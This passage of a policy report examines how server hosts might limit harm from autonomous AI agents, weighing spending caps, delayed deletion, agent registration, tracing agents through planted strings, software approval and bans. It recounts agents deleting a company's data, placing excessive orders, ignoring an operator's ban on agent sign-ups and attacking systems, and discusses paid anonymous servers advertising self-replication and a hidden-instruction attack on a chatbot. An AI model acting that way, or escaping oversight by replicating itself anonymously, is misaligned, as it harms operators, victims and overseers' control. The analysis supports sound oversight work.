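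According to prim.sh's product page, an agent requests a server and receives a price. It then pays from its wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment, which also serves as its only identification. The smallest server, with 1 GB of memory, costs $0.012 an hour, or $8.64 for a 30-day month. The page lists "Self-replicate" and "Stay anonymous" among the things agents can do, and says "Agents don't have passports."

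It also offers a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor for $1.10 an hour. That is enough memory for a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller model in the replication experiment. For about $790 a month, an agent could keep a copy of itself running there without a model provider or a named customer. The page is an advertisement, and it is unclear how many servers, if any, the company has rented out. skills.sh's *agentbox bootstrap* lists a similar offer from AgentBox, which charges $5 in stablecoin for a server with OpenClaw already running.

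These sellers may not own any machines. An example on prim.sh's page adds capacity from Hetzner, which would make prim.sh a reseller. Either company could shut down an agent's server after a complaint, but neither would have anyone to contact, and the agent could pay for another server from a new wallet a minute later.

Some small operators have tried to keep agents out altogether. stux (2026), who runs small online services, wrote in September that agents were ignoring his rule against agent sign-ups. He replaced it with a charge of €100 per account and €10 per email, which doubles if the agent ignores it. He seemed doubtful that he would be paid. Agents that ignore a ban will probably ignore the charges too, and the operator would need to know whom to bill. DN42's rule that only real people may take part has the same weakness, though its members talk to newcomers before admitting them.

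"Know Your Agent" proposals would admit agents that can show whom they work for. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) discusses financial markets, where a company dealing with an agent needs to know who authorised it and what limits it must observe. A host could ask for the same information. An agent ordering a server might present a signed statement that a particular customer has allowed it to rent two small servers and spend up to $30 a month, and the host could then refuse to rent it a third.

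Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI* and propose an independent register that links every agent to an identified person or company. They argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their plan, an agent's registration could be revoked, and organisations would deal only with registered agents. The paper lists agents outside the system as one of the plan's limits, and these would include the agents that most worry hosts.

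Cloudflare plans to let agents that use its new wallets identify themselves through their owner's account, but for now this is voluntary. A seller could offer identified agents a free trial, for example, and give unidentified agents a lower spending limit.

Even a compulsory register of AI agents would miss most of those running on virtual private servers. On an unmanaged VPS, a person usually signs up, passes any check the host requires and installs OpenClaw later. Because the host deals only with the person, it has no reason to ask for the agent's registration.

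## Should hosts restrict agent software?

A host can decide what its servers may do even if it never learns whether a customer has installed an agent. Its options range from waiting for complaints to banning autonomous agents. The table shows the estimated effect each option would have had on the four main incidents.

| Option | DN42 scan | $14,000 key theft | Attack through Modal | PocketOS deletion |
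|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to complaints | No effect | No effect | Possibly shorter | No effect |
| Safe default limits | Mostly prevented | Smaller loss, if the limits covered model use | Little effect | Data recoverable |
| Declared agents with a named person | Possibly shorter | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Approved software or uses | Probably no effect | No effect | Prevented only if Modal had rejected the open application | Probably no effect |
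| Ban on autonomous agents | Prevented if the operator obeyed | No effect | No effect | Prevented if the customer obeyed |

### Complaints and default limits

Responding to complaints is the mildest option. The host doesn't have to recognise agents, and honest customers lose nothing unless someone makes a false complaint about them. HostingMe's *VPS Hosting Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) comes close to this approach. Because VPS customers have root access, the company calls the policy "deliberately lighter touch" than its rules for shared web hosting. The policy is mainly meant to keep servers from endangering the network, other customers or anyone else.

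But a host can act on a complaint only if somebody notices the harm in time to make one. PocketOS lost its data in a single request. In the DN42 case and the $14,000 theft, the host's own customers were losing money and didn't know it yet. Only the attack through Modal lasted for days and had an outside victim. If Modal had stopped the container after an early complaint, the agents would have lost a relay and some of their tools, though they could have looked for another relay.

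To enforce default limits, such as a cap on orders or a waiting period before deletion, a host has to detect only the order or the deletion, which already passes through its own systems. These limits inconvenience only the few customers who need more than the default. At Modal, the default was already safe but the customer had changed it, so only a limit that customers could not remove would have helped.

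*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well is not enough, much as road safety needs traffic lights as well as driving lessons. Two of the nine kinds of infrastructure it describes are oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which undo them. Both are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas an ID for agents is useful only if other companies recognise it. A host could therefore start by introducing delayed deletion on its own and benefit immediately. Such tools are still scarce, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

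Chan and colleagues also propose "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from other traffic. A host could apply this idea by issuing access keys with limited permissions for agents, but a careless customer could still give an agent an ordinary key, so ordinary keys would need limits too.

### Declaring agents

A stricter host could require customers to declare any server that runs an agent and to name a person responsible for it. Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and a legal identity "identity binding" and compare it to a car's licence plate. The host could keep the name for emergencies without making it public.

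The declaration could also describe the agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest an "agent card" that records details such as the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. A host would need only the model provider's name, what the agent may do without approval, and a phone number that somebody answers at night.

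An honest customer could take a few minutes to fill in a form declaring which servers run agents. The host would have trouble finding customers who didn't fill it in, because a server that contacts a model provider all day may only be running a chatbot. Cautious customers might also declare every server, and the host couldn't then use their declarations to tell which ones run agents.

Declaring agents to the host would have changed little in the documented cases. Amazon already had an account holder to contact about the DN42 agent, and Modal's customer had no attacking agent to declare. A declaration would be more useful when an agent's owner has died or forgotten about it, if the form named a second person to contact.

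It may be possible to trace agents without registering them. The victim can't see which account is behind an agent's actions, and the model provider, which can see the account, can't see what the agent does in the outside world. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, in something the agent will read. The string then appears in the model provider's logs, and the provider can find the account by searching for the string within a narrow time window.

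An infrastructure provider could make such a request on a victim's behalf. In July, for instance, Hugging Face could have planted a code in a file that the intruders were likely to open and asked the main model providers to look for it. OpenAI might then have learned during the attack that the agents were its own, rather than a week after the attack ended.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could rewrite incoming text to remove unusual strings. For that case, the researchers use the content itself as the signal, such as an unusual combination of subject and page layout that the agent needs to do its task. The method doesn't work for an agent that runs its own model, because no outside provider has logs to search.

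### Approved software and bans

A host could allow only certain agent software or certain uses, but it would have to look inside an unmanaged VPS to enforce this. Imunify360's *Announcing Imunify for AI Agents* describes a product that checks each file access, network connection and command on a Linux server before it goes ahead. A customer with root access could remove the program unless the host kept control of it. Hosts can already see traffic and orders, so Imunify360, which is selling the product, overstates the problem when it claims that they currently have "no visibility" into what agents do.

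Requiring approval for agent software would burden customers with unusual needs. A researcher who changes an agent's code every day would need a new approval each time, or a general one that gave the host little information. Approval would also have been a poor safeguard in the documented cases. "Make an index of a hobbyist network" sounds harmless, and a well-reviewed program could have placed the same excessive orders with the same unrestricted key.

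A ban would be the most expensive option. Suppose 5% of the servers at the host with 100,000 servers run agents, and all 50 of its harmful servers are among them. The host would turn away 99 harmless agents for every harmful one, and would lose the €270,000 a year that those 5,000 servers bring in at €4.50 a month each.

A ban on installing agents on rented servers might miss the agents that do damage. The DN42 agent and the one at PocketOS did theirs by sending instructions to the host's management interface. An owner can run such an agent on a home computer and give it the host's key, so the ban would not cover it. If the host also banned agents from the interface, it would have to distinguish their requests from those of an ordinary script. Honest customers might obey anyway, which would reduce accidents and leave fewer forgotten agents running, but people who deliberately misuse agents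 would not.

### What counts as an agent?

Suppose three servers each send a large backup to another company at 3 a.m. On one, a timer started the backup program. On another, a coding assistant suggested the backup and a programmer approved it. On the third, an unsupervised agent decided a backup would be useful. All three run the same program and produce the same traffic.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) distinguishes a scheduled script, whose steps a programmer writes in advance, from an agent, which selects tools and works out intermediate steps as it runs. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what happens inside the program, which an infrastructure host can't see.

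A list of forbidden names would work no better. OpenClaw has already had five names, and anyone may release a copy under a sixth. The name also doesn't show how much freedom the owner has given the agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that handle money, describes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits, and a person approves exceptions. A delegated agent acts within a policy, with periodic human review. A fully autonomous agent receives only general goals and constraints. An OpenClaw owner can move an agent up this scale by changing a few settings, without installing anything new.

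Hosts can set rules about permissions without having to classify software. A host could refuse any order above a certain size until a person confirms it, whether the order came from a script, an assistant or an agent. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest in a 2024 paper that large purchases or heavy use of computing power could trigger a pause until the user approves, much as banks hold suspicious payments. Some ordinary automation would need an exemption.

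Hosts can apply rules about conduct to harm that permissions can't prevent. A ban on attacking other computers covers every program, so the host doesn't need to know whether a model chose the target. A rule about agents makes sense mainly where the host can check the agent's settings, as a managed agent host can.

### How much responsibility can a host fairly bear?

Hosts earn money from agents and advertise to the agents' owners, so it seems fair that they should bear some of the cost. They can object that they earn very little: at €30 an hour for staff time, a ten-minute investigation costs €5, more than a month's rent for a €4.50 server. But few servers need investigating. If the host in the earlier example checked all of its roughly 1,045 alerts once, the work would cost about five cents per server, averaged across all its servers. That is affordable even in this market, although smaller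 hosts would struggle to staff this at night.

A better reason for giving hosts responsibility is that they can cut a server off and the victim can't. The host may also be the only party the victim can reach, because the server's address identifies the host. The operator may be asleep, dead or, like OpenAI in July, unaware that the agent is theirs. This is a strong argument for making hosts answer complaints and stop attacks, but a weak one for making them pay compensation, because being easy to find doesn't put them at fault.

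Hosts' objection that they see too little to prevent harm is true of an agent's instructions and conversations, but they can limit orders without seeing either. They rarely need to judge intent during an attack, although they also object that they can't. Tang and Saadé point out that defenders can often isolate a system or revoke access without knowing who is ultimately behind the activity. Intent matters more afterward, when the host has time to ask about it before deciding whether to restore the server.

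The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a customer who dislikes one host's rules can rent a similar server elsewhere within minutes. i2Coalition's *Secure Hosting Alliance (SHA)* describes the industry's price competition as a "race to the bottom" and proposes shared standards with a "Trusted Host" mark. Imunify360's *Why agents change the security picture* argues that a secure OpenClaw server would set a host apart while competitors are still debating whether to accept agents. Neither page shows that customers will pay more for a safer host. However, a modest cap would drive away few customers, because most would never reach it. Bans and long approval procedures are much more likely to send business to lax hosts.

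Tang and Saadé warn that platforms held responsible for agents may severely restrict them. They also warn that adoption will be cautious and uneven if the organisations that deploy agents bear all the responsibility, and that victims may get no help if nobody knows who is responsible. Microsoft funded their paper and also rents out servers, so it has an interest in the warning about platforms. That warning is still plausible, since a host that had to pay for every attack would have good reason to ban agents. A host required only to act on complaints and offer basic caps would have much less reason to ban them.

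### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's purpose, instructions and keys | Permissions, spending limits, shutdown | Minutes to set limits, hours a week to supervise |
| Developer of the agent software | Default settings and known weaknesses, but little about each installation | Future versions | One change protects everyone who updates |
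| Model provider | Requests to the model and the account behind them | Access to the model | Costly at scale, with a risk of blocking harmless work |
| Infrastructure host | Account, orders and traffic | Server, network and management interface | Low for caps, high for inspecting servers |
| Managed agent host | All of that, plus the agent's configuration and often its commands | Also default settings and updates | One change protects all its customers |

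The operator can usually prevent a mistake most easily, because nobody else knows what the agent is supposed to do. JertLinc could have written a spending limit in seconds. But the agent might not have followed that instruction, whereas a cap enforced by Amazon would have held. Hosts can therefore enforce limits more reliably than operators can, even though operators know better which limits an agent needs.

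Industry groups have tried to divide responsibility more formally. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) breaks an AI system into components and makes exactly one party accountable for each. In its example, hidden instructions trick a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's known weakness to such tricks, the cloud company for keeping its customers' systems apart, the application's developer for the missing access controls, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

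The same method would usefully divide responsibility in the DN42 case. JertLinc would be responsible for handing over an unrestricted key, Amazon for whether customers can set a limit that takes effect in time, and the developer of the agent software for whether the program asks before making a large purchase. Each would be responsible regardless of the others' failures.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot pass that accountability to anyone else. This gives a victim a single person to pursue, but little immediate help if that person is unreachable, so someone else still needs a duty to stop the server.

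Infrastructure hosts don't always appear in these schemes. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, users and the companies whose services agents interact with. A company that only rents out the machine is hard to place in any of these groups. But Amazon and Railway would fit the last one, since the agents were using their management interfaces.

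#### Anthropic's restriction on OpenClaw

A model provider can affect agents at every host at once. From 5 April 2026, for example, Anthropic no longer let Claude subscriptions cover use through outside tools such as OpenClaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Owners could still connect their agents to Claude by buying extra usage or paying through an API key.

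Anthropic's stated reason was capacity, not safety. Boris Cherny, who heads its coding agent Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web (2026) reported that an OpenClaw agent working nonstop for a day can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices. The most relevant subscription cost $200 a month, an amount the agent would use up in one to five hours.

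The change applied to harmful and harmless agents alike, and an owner who paid more could keep running either kind. It may still have had some effect on safety. An owner who pays for each request has a reason to watch for a runaway agent, but also risks a much larger bill before noticing one.

The restriction soon weakened. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that subscribers could still run OpenClaw through "claude -p", a command that lets scripts use Claude Code. So even a model provider had trouble blocking one named program while allowing another that could do its work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced separate credits for such automated use in May. Anthropic paused that plan before its June start date. Its *Use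 the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) then stated that use through third-party apps still counted towards subscription limits.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's planned stock market listing and a looming price war with OpenAI probably contributed to the pause. OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, had already pointed out that his new employer, OpenAI, still supported the software, as did several Chinese companies. Strict model providers can therefore lose customers to more permissive ones, just as strict hosts can. But far fewer companies offer leading models than offer cheap servers, so a common rule among model providers would be easier to agree on and harder to avoid.

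### Does a managed agent host owe more?

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, designs its main measures for companies that run an AI system and serve it to users, which is roughly what a managed agent host does. Such a company can attach identifiers to an agent's requests, watch for clear violations as they happen and keep logs. It could detect and block a forbidden purchase, for example, without storing the customer's conversations.

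They expect much less of companies that only supply computing power. They consider oversight by those companies mainly for large deployments, which use enough resources to be noticeable. One agent on a $12 server would not qualify. They also warn that a few such companies dominate the market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) divides responsibility in a similar way. Under its framework, responsibility moves from users towards application developers and agent platform providers as agents become more autonomous. Platform providers have the primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's use of tools. A managed agent host that runs the platform would therefore find it hard to argue that its customer is "solely responsible" for those controls.

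A managed host can fairly say that it doesn't write the customer's instructions. If a customer tells an agent to harass a former colleague, the host's safe settings may not prevent it, and most of the blame belongs to the customer. The host could also argue that extra duties will raise its prices and push people towards unmanaged servers, where nobody checks the settings. That is a real risk for customers who can manage a server themselves, but a smaller one for buyers of a product like Klaus, who chose it so that they would never have to type a command.

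The extra duty should therefore cover what the managed host controls: requiring approval for purchases and mass email by default, installing security updates promptly, and providing a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its chat window. If the customer deliberately turns off a safeguard after a clear warning, the customer takes on more responsibility. Providers of one-click images have an intermediate level of responsibility. DigitalOcean chooses the image's cautious defaults but doesn't run the agent afterwards, so it is less responsible than a managed host for what happens next. It is still responsible for its setup guide, which tells customers to loosen those defaults without first limiting what the agent may do to other people's systems.
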